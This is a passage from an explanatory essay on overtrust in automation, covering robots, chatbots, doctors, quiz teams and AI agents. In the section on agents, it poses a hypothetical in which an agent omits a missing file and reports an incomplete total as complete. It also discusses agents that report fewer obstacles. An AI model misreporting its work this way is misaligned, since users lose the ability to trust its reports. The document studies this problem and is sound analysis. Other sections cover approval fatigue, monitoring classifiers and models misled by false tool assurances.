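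The name Full Self-Driving is a bolder claim than Autopilot, and European officials objected to it even as they moved towards allowing the system. Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version in April 2026 but stressed that a car with it "is not self-driving". Germany's transport minister called the name "somewhat misleading", as TechRadar reported in *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology*. In October 2026 Tesla started calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, but its US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for much the same technology. If European and American drivers use the system differently, the name may not be the reason, because the European version is also more restrictive.

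On 16 October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had allowed California customers to sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that the judges saw too many individual questions about what each buyer had read before buying. They did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone. Tesla denies the allegations, and the case continues.

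The lawsuit concerns Tesla's statement that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The buyers say they paid for software that does not work. Even if they win, they will have shown that a false belief led them to overpay, not that it led them to take their eyes off the road.

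## Robots

Drivers choose their cars, but people often meet a robot they did not choose and know little about it beyond how it looks and what someone has told them.

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard define overtrust as a misunderstanding of risk in which a person underestimates the chance that a robot will fail, the loss if it does, or both. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, quotes this definition. Lee and See describe overtrust as trust that exceeds what the machine can do, so their account covers only the chance of failure.

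### Chance and loss

Suppose a cat owner goes on holiday and leaves a robot to feed the cat. The robot jams on one day in 100, and a jam that nobody notices leads to a £300 vet's bill. Phoning a neighbour to check costs £1, including the bother. The average loss from not phoning is £3 a day, so the owner should phone.

An owner who thinks the robot jams on one day in 400 expects to lose only 75p a day, and so doesn't phone. An owner who knows the true rate but thinks a jam would cost £75 expects the same loss. The first owner needs to learn how often the robot jams, while the second needs to learn enough about cats to estimate the cost of a jam correctly.

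Two smaller mistakes can together have the same effect. If an owner thinks the robot jams on one day in 200 and that a jam costs £150, the owner will again estimate the expected loss at 75p. Either mistake alone would have given an estimate of £1.50, and the owner would have phoned.

The experiment in *The Development of Overtrust* used a similar story, in which participants imagined that they were on holiday and could either call to check on the robot feeding their cat or go on a jungle trip. The robot failed after several successful feedings, and the researchers counted participants who had skipped the call as overtrusting. But the cat was imaginary, and some participants may have chosen the trip because it appealed to them, without having any opinion about the robot.

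Aroyo and colleagues developed their 2021 research agenda from an online workshop with 25 participants. They place overtrust within the older category of misuse, which they describe as using automation under false beliefs. They credit this description to Parasuraman and Riley, although Parasuraman and Riley's definition also covers people who rely on a machine despite knowing the risk.

The agenda calls for work on definitions, deception, human likeness, the wider systems in which robots operate, legal liability, and education. Deception and human likeness are rarely concerns with an autopilot, but people may believe a robot has good intentions as well as ability, and its designer can encourage that belief on purpose or by accident.

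### The emergency guide robot

The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Li and colleagues. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how it worked. The volunteers, mostly students, did not know there would be an emergency. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each of them to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers it went into the wrong room first and circled twice.

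The volunteers then shut the door and filled in a survey. Meanwhile, artificial smoke in the hallway set off an alarm. When they opened the door they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red, with white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in by a different door, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it guide them badly. Thirteen people is a small sample, but it implies, with about 95 per cent confidence, that at least 79 per cent of similar people would do the same (0.79¹³ is about 0.05).

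The researchers then tried worse robots on 16 more people. Some stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said they had broken down. Others pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) quotes Robinette telling R&D Magazine that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the extra 16 followed it.

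Wagner, who worked on the experiment, concluded that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do".

### Other reasons to follow

The volunteers may have had better reasons for following the robot. The smoke was in the hallway they had entered through, and the robot pointed to a real exit elsewhere. Its earlier mistakes showed that it was a slow guide, but it had eventually reached the conference room, so following it away from the smoke might have been sensible.

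The participants may also have doubted that there was a fire. Wagner's slides for the talk *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* report that participants rated the emergency low for realism and that few noticed the exit sign. A student who assumes that a university wouldn't expose volunteers to a real fire would correctly expect almost no harm from following the robot.

The participants may instead have been obeying the researchers, who had told them to follow the robot. A reader of the Schneier on Security post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) suggested that the robot stood in for whoever gave that instruction. The researchers thought the robot might have become an "authority figure".

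The point about the smoke does not apply to the dark room, because no way out was visible through it. Most people in that condition still did not leave the way they had come in. But there were only six of them, and they too may have thought the fire was staged.

People do lose trust in a bad guide when the setting is calmer. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) had people navigate two timed virtual mazes, with the option of a robot guide each time. After the robot performed poorly, about half reported less trust in it, and people's stated trust closely matched their decisions to use it. These participants were at home and had a clear choice. If the volunteers in the smoky hallway held a false belief, the setting probably helped produce it.

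The timing of a robot's apology or promise also affects trust. In later virtual evacuations, the robot displayed one or the other after taking a roundabout route. Wagner's slides show trust at about 23 per cent when the message came early and 70 per cent when it came late. The robot had performed equally badly in both cases, so a settled opinion of its ability can't explain the difference.

*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) repeated the fire alarm experiment with 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95 per cent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The original result is therefore hard to dismiss as a fluke. The study doesn't show why people follow, and following a robot that leads to an exit is not obviously a mistake.

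### The robot at the dormitory door

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) avoided some of these problems because its participants did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers left a small wheeled robot outside locked student residences at Harvard. As people approached, a hidden operator had it play "Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers in, and the students had received an email about thieves less than a week earlier.

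| Robot asking to enter | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Carrying cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The cookies came in a clear box with the name of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub. Almost everyone who met the robot with the cookies thought it was delivering them, while people who met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for. Only the robot's apparent purpose differed, so this is good evidence that a false belief about purpose can lead people to let a robot in.

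The study by Booth and colleagues is weaker evidence that people trust robots in particular, because it counted every successful entry as overtrust, whatever the reason. One woman admitted that she had helped only so she could share the video. People also hold doors for other people. In a US government test cited in the study, undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas on 71 of 75 attempts.

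In 15 trials somebody mentioned that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and in 13 of those they let it in anyway. Whether this was reckless depends on how likely they thought a bomb was. If a bomb would do £100 million of harm and the chance of one is one in a million, opening the door costs £100 on average, which is a lot to pay to avoid seeming rude. At one in a billion it costs 10p. Some may have thought of a bomb only when the researchers asked about their concerns afterwards. Booth and colleagues suggest that residents assumed someone else would deal with the danger. Skitka tested this kind of shared responsibility with pairs of students.

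### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, recorded both what people thought of a robot and what they did. Participants acted as drone operators. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right.

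The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answers 58.3 per cent of the time. Their initial answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but their answers after a disagreement were right in 53.8 per cent. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed their answers after 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

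The case for a false belief is fairly strong here. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. In both experiments, those who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not simply to conform. This evidence is weakened by the fact that people gave their ratings after the task, when someone who had deferred 4 times out of 6 had a motive to think well of the robot.

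Participants would have had difficulty discovering that their belief was false, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have noticed something wrong with a robot that disagreed half the time. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with someone who was right 72 per cent of the time on about 32 per cent of trials (0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.9). In about one game in six, it would disagree at least six times out of 12 by chance. The only other evidence participants had was the robot's description of itself as fallible but programmed to process images. In the first experiment, those who changed their answer had been only 49 per cent confident in it, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept theirs. Switching is the right choice for someone who is that unsure and thinks their partner is better.

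The participants also seem to have thought about the loss, since they were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy".

### Bodies, faces and attention

Half of the people in Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment met a life-sized humanoid robot, and the other half saw it projected on a screen. Those who met it rated it as slightly more intelligent, but its physical presence made no detectable difference to how often people gave way. In the second experiment, people reversed their answers 67.9 per cent of the time with the on-screen humanoid, 68.9 per cent with a machine that talked in the same way but had no human form, and 65.1 per cent with one that gave its verdicts in a text box. Talking may have raised the rate by three or four percentage points, but the human shape did not raise it.

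A robot's body may matter more for other requests. In an earlier study by W. A. Bainbridge and colleagues, people were more likely to throw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room suggested it than when the robot appeared on a screen. Holbrook and colleagues think the effect depends on whether the robot seems suited to the job, and sorting images doesn't require a face.

Aroyo and colleagues point out that a robot's likeness to humans could even reduce overtrust. Someone who thinks of the robot as a person may expect it to make mistakes like a person.

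An experiment with a robot dog suggests that this may not help much. Eighty students took turns with the dog to search for cubes that held the key to a code (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Cognitive Trust in HRI*). The dog was either good or bad at finding the right cubes. It also either followed the student, hopping at a success and lowering its head at a failure, or ignored the student. A hidden researcher controlled the dog.

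Each student then solved nine visual puzzles, seeing the dog's answer to each one first. The dog was wrong on five. Students who had searched with an incompetent but attentive dog copied about as many of its wrong answers as those who had searched with a competent one. Students whose dog had been both incompetent and inattentive copied fewer.

The researchers had told the students that the robot dog was still learning and might make mistakes. Some students still treated its attentiveness as a sign of ability. One said, "it shows how sophisticated it is; you can definitely rely on it". But performing one function well doesn't show that a robot will perform another well. Other students forgave the dog's errors because they made errors too. Aroyo and colleagues hoped for this response, but these students also went on trusting the dog.

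The difference in copying was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05), although the difference in stated trust was much clearer. The students received credits or coupons for taking part, so they lost little by copying a wrong answer.

### Following a robot despite doubts

A robot's pleasant manner doesn't always make up for its errors. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), students did construction-style tasks with a robot that used facial expressions and sounds to apologise for its errors. They felt better about the interaction, but their belief in the robot's reliability only partly recovered, and even two errors made them less willing to give it more work. Unlike the volunteers in the smoke, they could see the robot fail at the same job they were about to give it again.

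People may also doubt a robot's judgement while accepting its information. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who received advice from a robot often questioned whether a computer could understand morality. None reported following the advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But these are written accounts, which may not reflect how people act. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine also correctly described what they should have done.

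Participants in *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) were more likely to follow a family healthcare robot than a person's memory when the two conflicted. Many did so even though they suspected that the robot had malfunctioned or that somebody had tampered with it. Whether the robot communicated with high or low transparency made no difference. The researchers call this overtrust and suggest mental laziness as one cause.

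A person can have good reason to suspect that a robot is wrong even when the robot is probably right. Suppose a man remembers taking his evening pill, but the robot's log shows that he didn't. He thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the log is wrong, which leaves a 70 per cent chance that his memory is. Whether he should take the pill still depends on how much harm each mistake would do, because a second dose may be much more dangerous than a missed one.

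## Language models and AI agents

A robot that keeps a log of pills does one job, and its owner can learn how well it does that job. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text in reply to text, and people use the same model for almost any task they can put into words.

A travel agent might use a chatbot to translate emails from hotels, plan walking tours, add up the cost of a trip and answer questions about visas. She needs to judge its reliability separately for each task, because it may be excellent at one and poor at another. She can see at once when a walking tour makes no sense, but she may not learn that a visa answer was wrong until a client is stuck at an airport.

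Her sense of what is difficult won't help much either, because language models do not always fail where people would. A model that can explain the visa rules of 40 countries may still miscount the nights in a booking, which she would not expect of a person. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which one AI player had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. Their atomic numbers are 5 and 9, so the answer is nitrogen, number 7. The AI used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with a stated confidence of 93 per cent.

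That wrong answer came with an explanation, just as a correct one would have. A colleague guessing about visas may hesitate or change the subject, but a chatbot's guess can read exactly like a well-founded answer.

Companies also replace their models every few months, so the travel agent may be right about her chatbot in March and wrong about it in September. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* advises people who write tests of AI use to measure what the AI can do alone on each task, and to repeat the measurement whenever the model changes, but few ordinary users do this.

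### Inferring one ability from another

Most people try a chatbot on a few questions and infer how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this inference by measuring

*change in belief = b(x | x′) − b(x)*

Here *b(x)* is a person's estimate of the chance that a model will answer question *x* correctly, and *b(x | x′)* is their estimate after seeing the model's answer to a different question, *x′*.

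They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and reasoning puzzles. Most randomly drawn pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers used a program to find pairs that would. The changes were regular enough for the program to predict them from the wording of the questions.

When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who has tried both gives the first model only arithmetic. She gives the second all her mathematics because she assumes that a model that can do the harder calculus can also do the easier kind, so it gets her single-variable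 questions wrong.

If she has 100 questions of each type, the first model gets 100 right and none wrong, and the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. Suppose a right answer is worth £1 and a wrong one costs £*L*. The first model is then worth £100 to her and the second is worth £(200 − 100*L*), so the better model leaves her worse off whenever a wrong answer costs more than £1.

The people in the survey judged an unnamed, hypothetical model and gave it no work to do. Vafa and colleagues calculated which questions people would have chosen, but did not observe them choosing. Still, people seem to generalise this way in practice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a study in which non-experts writing instructions for a language model drew general conclusions from single examples.

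### How an answer reads

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read answers from three language models and estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Each participant judged 40 answers, shown with the model's explanations.

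On the exam questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right answer higher about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The probability that the models assigned to their answers, which users do not normally see, was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models' explanations therefore left out useful information about which answers to doubt.

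The researchers then varied the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. The shortest had 9 and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at judging whether those answers were right. Since the answer to each question stayed the same, this is good evidence that wording alone can create a false belief about a machine. It is less clear whether fluent wording also makes doctors accept more wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

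The quiz players in Gor and colleagues' tournament tended to pick answers whose explanations quoted the question or resembled its wording. Coherent reasoning and evidence of understanding the question were better signs that an answer was right.

Overrating the models did little harm in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. After judging each of the model's exam answers, participants gave their own, which matched the model's 82 per cent of the time. When the two differed, the participant was right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent. Although participants overrated the models, they would have done slightly better by following them more, because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on the models' answers. Overrating a model would do more harm to someone who could look the answer up.

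The size of the overestimate also depends on the questions. The researchers chose a set on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the two models answered only 55 and 50 per cent of the exam questions correctly, so people who expected the accuracy they were used to from a chatbot would have looked overconfident. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are now several generations old, and their scores are out of date. The finding about length is more likely to last because it concerns readers.

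### Doctors given wrong advice

In 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether doctors would follow a chatbot's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the experiment, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

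Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors did not affect scores on the three cases without them, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, so some never saw its errors.

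All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Knowing in general that a chatbot could be wrong did not protect them from errors in particular cases. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group that worked without the chatbot, so the gap between the groups combines the loss of correct advice with the harm from wrong advice, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

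### Puzzles with a chatbot to hand

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people each solved seven puzzles of this type. Two-thirds of them could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

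| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer without thinking it through. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents it as part of a theory in which AI is a third mode of human thinking, alongside intuition and deliberation. But the experiments didn't record how people reached their answers, so someone who puzzled over the pen for five minutes, settled on 20p and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered.

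The figure of 79.8 per cent also overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Wrong advice reduced the share of puzzles solved by 14.3 percentage points. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8 per cent of puzzles, and the whole loss must have come from those, so the chatbot turned about 27 of every 100 answers on them from right to wrong (14.3 ÷ 0.528). In about 53 more of every 100, people gave the chatbot's wrong answer but would have been wrong without it.

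The chatbot was right about half the time, so somebody who copied every answer would have solved about 50 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than the 45.8 per cent that people solved on their own. Participants with the chatbot averaged about 51 per cent, but they overrated the result. Their confidence was nearly 12 points higher than that of people without a chatbot, although they solved only about 5 points more of the puzzles.

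In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit made them worse at solving puzzles alone (32.6 per cent correct, compared with 46.9 per cent without a limit). But they followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with no limit, 72.3 per cent of the time compared with 74.6 per cent. If people accepted wrong advice mainly because they were in a hurry, the limit should have raised this figure.

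The third experiment suggests that effort matters in another way. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. Being told that an answer they had copied was wrong may have corrected their opinion of the chatbot. But a lower opinion of the chatbot can't explain why they also did much better on the one puzzle they had to solve without it, 64.2 per cent compared with 42.4. They were probably trying harder, or had learned to distrust the first answer that came to mind.

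Belief seems to have played a part too. In all three experiments, people who reported more trust in AI were more affected by whether its answers were right. They reported their trust after doing the puzzles, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

Using AI can also give people a false belief about their own ability. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who had never used it, but 17 per cent worse than them in an exam without it. If the AI users had judged their progress by the practice sessions, they would have overestimated it.

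### Quiz players who ignored good advice

People do not always defer to AI so easily. Gor and colleagues ran a tournament with 23 experienced quiz players and 16 AI players. The AI players were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. Each team had up to three people and two AIs.

On some questions the team agreed on an answer, saw what the two AIs had answered and why, and then gave a final answer. The team's first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and its final answers 81.7 per cent. Misuse, in which the team gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one, occurred in 1.7 per cent of the cases where it could have. Disuse, in which the team failed to take up an AI's right answer, was more common but still rare, at 3.9 per cent.

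By contrast, the wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's first experiment probably led people to miss more than half of the questions they would otherwise have got right. The quiz players had more experience, and they had committed to an answer before seeing any advice. They could also compare two AIs, so when the AIs disagreed, the players could tell that at least one was wrong.

Comparing answers could also mislead the players. When a player and one AI made the same mistake, the player missed the other AI's right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, players who had been right abandoned their answer more than 10 per cent of the time. It is sensible to treat agreement as evidence, but two language models may make the same mistake for the same reason, and then the second answer adds little evidence.

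On other questions the AIs could buzz in and answer without asking anyone, unless their team had muted them. A right answer earned ten points. A wrong one could cost five and shut the whole team out of the question. Suppose an AI's answers are right with probability *p*, and its human teammates would otherwise have answered correctly with probability *h* and stayed silent the rest of the time. Ignoring the other team, the AI is worth having when

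*10p − 5(1 − p) > 10h, or p > (1 + 2h) ÷ 3*

If the people on a team would have got half the questions right, the AI must be right more than two-thirds of the time to be worth leaving unmuted. The AIs were right on about 71 per cent of their buzzes, only slightly above that threshold, so a team had to judge its AI quite accurately to know whether to mute it.

Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. But when Gor and colleagues compared the teams' decisions with a strategy based on knowing every question and answer in advance, they found that 73 per cent came too late and 18 per cent too early. A team that waits to see three or four answers before muting a bad AI loses some points, but waiting is not necessarily a mistake.

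The teams' beliefs about the AIs became more accurate with practice. At first the teams knew only the AIs' nicknames, but by the end they were choosing teammates roughly in order of ability. They also got better at picking the right answer when the AIs disagreed. Quiz players find out within seconds whether an answer was right, while the travel agent doesn't get such quick feedback about visas.

### What an agent leaves out

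Everyone in these experiments could at least read the answer before using it. An *AI agent* uses a language model to carry out a whole task, for example by opening files, running programs and changing code. The user often sees only the agent's report at the end.

Suppose the treasurer of a charity asks an agent to add up the year's donations from 12 monthly files. The file for August is missing, so the agent adds up the other 11 and reports the result as the total for the year. The treasurer is right that the agent is good at sums, but she falsely believes that it added up all 12 files, because its report didn't mention that one was missing.

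Users learn from experience how far to trust an agent's report when it mentions no obstacles, but a new version of the agent can make such reports less reliable. Suppose something blocks the agent's work in one task out of five, and its reports mention nine out of ten of these obstacles. About 2.4 per cent of the reports that mention no obstacle then omit one (0.02 ÷ 0.82). If a new version mentions only half of the obstacles, the figure rises to about 11 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.9). A user who learned to trust these reports from the old version would now be wrong more than four times as often, and could not tell from the reports that anything had changed.

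The officers of the Royal Majesty had a similar false belief about what their GPS receiver was doing, but its screen displayed the letters "DR" the whole time. The treasurer, however, could not find the gap in August by rereading the agent's report. She would have to look at the files or ask how many of them the agent had used.

### Approving without reading

Some agents ask permission before they act, which should let users catch mistakes as the agent works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the requests.

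A 97 per cent approval rate does not prove that anyone approved without reading, because a perfectly careful user would approve that many if 97 commands in 100 were harmless. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. According to the software site Hyrax, people stopped only 143 of 1,053. They stopped roughly 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

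The decline may be due to fatigue, or people may have come to believe the requests were safe after seeing so many harmless ones. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations. Fifty harmless requests in a row are weak grounds for believing the requests are safe, since they are still compatible with a danger rate of about 6 per cent (3 ÷ 50).

Reading every request may not be worth the user's time. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and does £500 of damage, and that reading a request costs 10p of the user's time. Reading saves an average of 50p per request if the user catches every dangerous command, but only 8.5p if they catch 17 per cent and 2.5p if they catch 5 per cent. Reading is therefore worthwhile for a fully attentive user, but at the detection rates in the test, a half-attentive one would do better to stop.

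Users do seem to read the plans that the agent proposes before starting a task. Hyrax reports that they reject 39 per cent of these plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests with little attention. But a user may reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they would spot a dangerous one.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was handing most approvals to a second automated system. That system blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, far more than the human testers did, but let 116 through. The change replaces one form of reliance with another, and users who think the new system stops everything are mistaken. Anthropic, which sells the product, says that business customers who use the automatic mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to code), but these customers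 may already have been more productive.

Lighter checking may do no visible damage. Suppose a team of developers uses AI to double its output from 1,000 changes a year to 2,000, and checks each one less closely. It used to reverse 20 changes a year and now reverses 40, so it still reverses 2 per cent of its changes. If the team were relying on AI where it should not, that percentage would probably rise.

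A steady share of reversed changes would be good evidence against a large increase in serious errors, but it could hide some smaller ones. Developers may fix a fault with another change instead of reversing the first, and unnoticed faults aren't counted. The team also has twice as many reversals to deal with.

### Outdated low expectations

As models improve, a belief that was once accurate can become too pessimistic and lead to disuse. Suppose the travel agent found two years ago that her chatbot got one visa question in ten wrong. A wrong answer costs her £100 on average. Looking up the rule on an embassy's website takes £3 worth of her time and catches every error, so it is worthwhile if the error rate is above 3 per cent. The current version is wrong once in 100 times, but she still believes the old figure and looks up every rule, spending £3 worth of time per question to avoid an average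 loss of £1.

She could correct the belief by noticing how seldom her checks find anything. A colleague who gave up on chatbots two years ago has no such chance, just as the depot worker who distrusted the machine and sorted by hand had none. One bad experience may be enough to cause this distrust. Qadir and Mumtaz cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues on *algorithm aversion*, in which people who saw an algorithm and a person make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the person.

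An early experiment with chatbots in medicine shows how much good advice people can leave unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' diagnoses. Fifty doctors worked on up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. If the doctors with access had submitted the model's answers, they would have gained most of those 16 points instead of 2.

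A low opinion of the model could explain this, and so could a lack of skill, since a doctor who asks a chatbot one narrow question about a case will get less from it than one who gives it the whole case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and that the benefits may be larger when doctors have had AI training. Training could help with either problem, because it changes both what doctors expect from the model and how they question it.

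The doctors in this trial made too little use of good advice, while those in Pakistan followed bad advice. Qadir and Mumtaz suggest that novices generally rely on AI too much and experts too little. The doctors in Pakistan do not fit this pattern, since they were hardly novices. The quiz tournament fits it loosely, though nine teams are too few to establish a rule. One of the strong teams tended to ignore good advice, one of the weak teams tended to accept bad advice, and middling teams struck the best balance.

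Underrating AI can also lead to misplaced trust in people. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes roughly 700 simulated runs in which a current model succeeded despite many of the usual ways of making a task hard. An employer who believes no AI could do such a task alone may give it to job applicants and hire someone who only copied an AI's answer.

### Language models as users of tools

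Language models increasingly rely on other software, as pilots and radiologists do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied models that checked code for security flaws with the help of a *static analyser*, a program that inspects code without running it. Such a tool may raise an alarm, for instance that a number could go out of range, or give an assurance, for instance that an earlier line has already checked the number.

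The researchers took pairs of functions (short pieces of a program), one with a known flaw and the other with it repaired. They gave the models either true notes from the analyser or false ones that a careful reader could refute from the code. In one case they gave a false assurance that line 12 checked a number, when that line only ended the function. The full study covered 916 pairs and 11 model set-ups from four companies.

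False assurances misled many of the models. With true notes, deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of the flawed functions, but with false assurances about the same operations, 64 per cent. False alarms had the opposite effect. The same model correctly cleared 67 per cent of the repaired functions with true notes and 79 per cent with false alarms. The alarm apparently led it to examine the line in question, where it found the supposedly missing check, whereas an assurance gave it no reason to look.

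Some models call nearly everything flawed, so a false alarm can hardly change their verdicts. To allow for this, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

*asymmetry = rise in "safe" verdicts after false assurances − rise in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms*

A positive figure means that the models gave more weight to false assurances. The researchers developed this measure on four set-ups, then tested it on seven new models. The average asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.10 to 0.24. Four of the seven models found 13 to 19 percentage points fewer flaws when they had false assurances.

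Accepting a tool's assurance unchecked can be sensible if the tool is nearly always right and checking takes a lot of work. Here the models already had the code, and giving two of them all of the analyser's true notes raised their accuracy by only about two percentage points. Relying on the analyser therefore offered little benefit and risked a much larger loss of accuracy when it was wrong.

The results resemble the omission errors of the students in Skitka's experiment, who missed events that their aid did not flag. They differ from the results of the simulated engine fire, in which every pilot acted on a false alarm. But a pilot with a fire warning has to decide quickly, while the models could reread the code.

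The experiment measures only verdicts, so it doesn't depend on whether a language model can hold a false belief, which is debatable. The models' written answers disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances, which fits the idea that the models checked the alarms but not the assurances. However, such explanations don't reliably show what produced a verdict. Nine of the 11 set-ups ran without the step-by-step reasoning mode that many current models offer, and each model was given one function at a time. An agent that can search the whole program and run it might catch more of the false assurances.

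## What reduces misuse

A remedy for misuse has to fit its cause. If a bookkeeper skips checking invoices because she underestimates how often her program misreads them, telling her the correct error rate would be enough. It wouldn't help if she already knew the rate and skipped the check anyway. Yet most trials have tested remedies without first establishing why the participants relied on the machine.

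Remedies can also overshoot and cause disuse, which a trial will miss if it counts only the wrong advice that people accept.

### Stating the machine's limits

Telling people what a machine cannot do is easy, but it has often failed to prevent misuse. The students in Skitka's experiment followed an aid they knew was fallible, and some drivers in Victor and colleagues' study hit an object in plain view even though they had heard about the car's limits.

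*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of disclosure on 418 British adults. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions. Every image came with an AI's score for the likelihood of melanoma, a second score for how dependable the first was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

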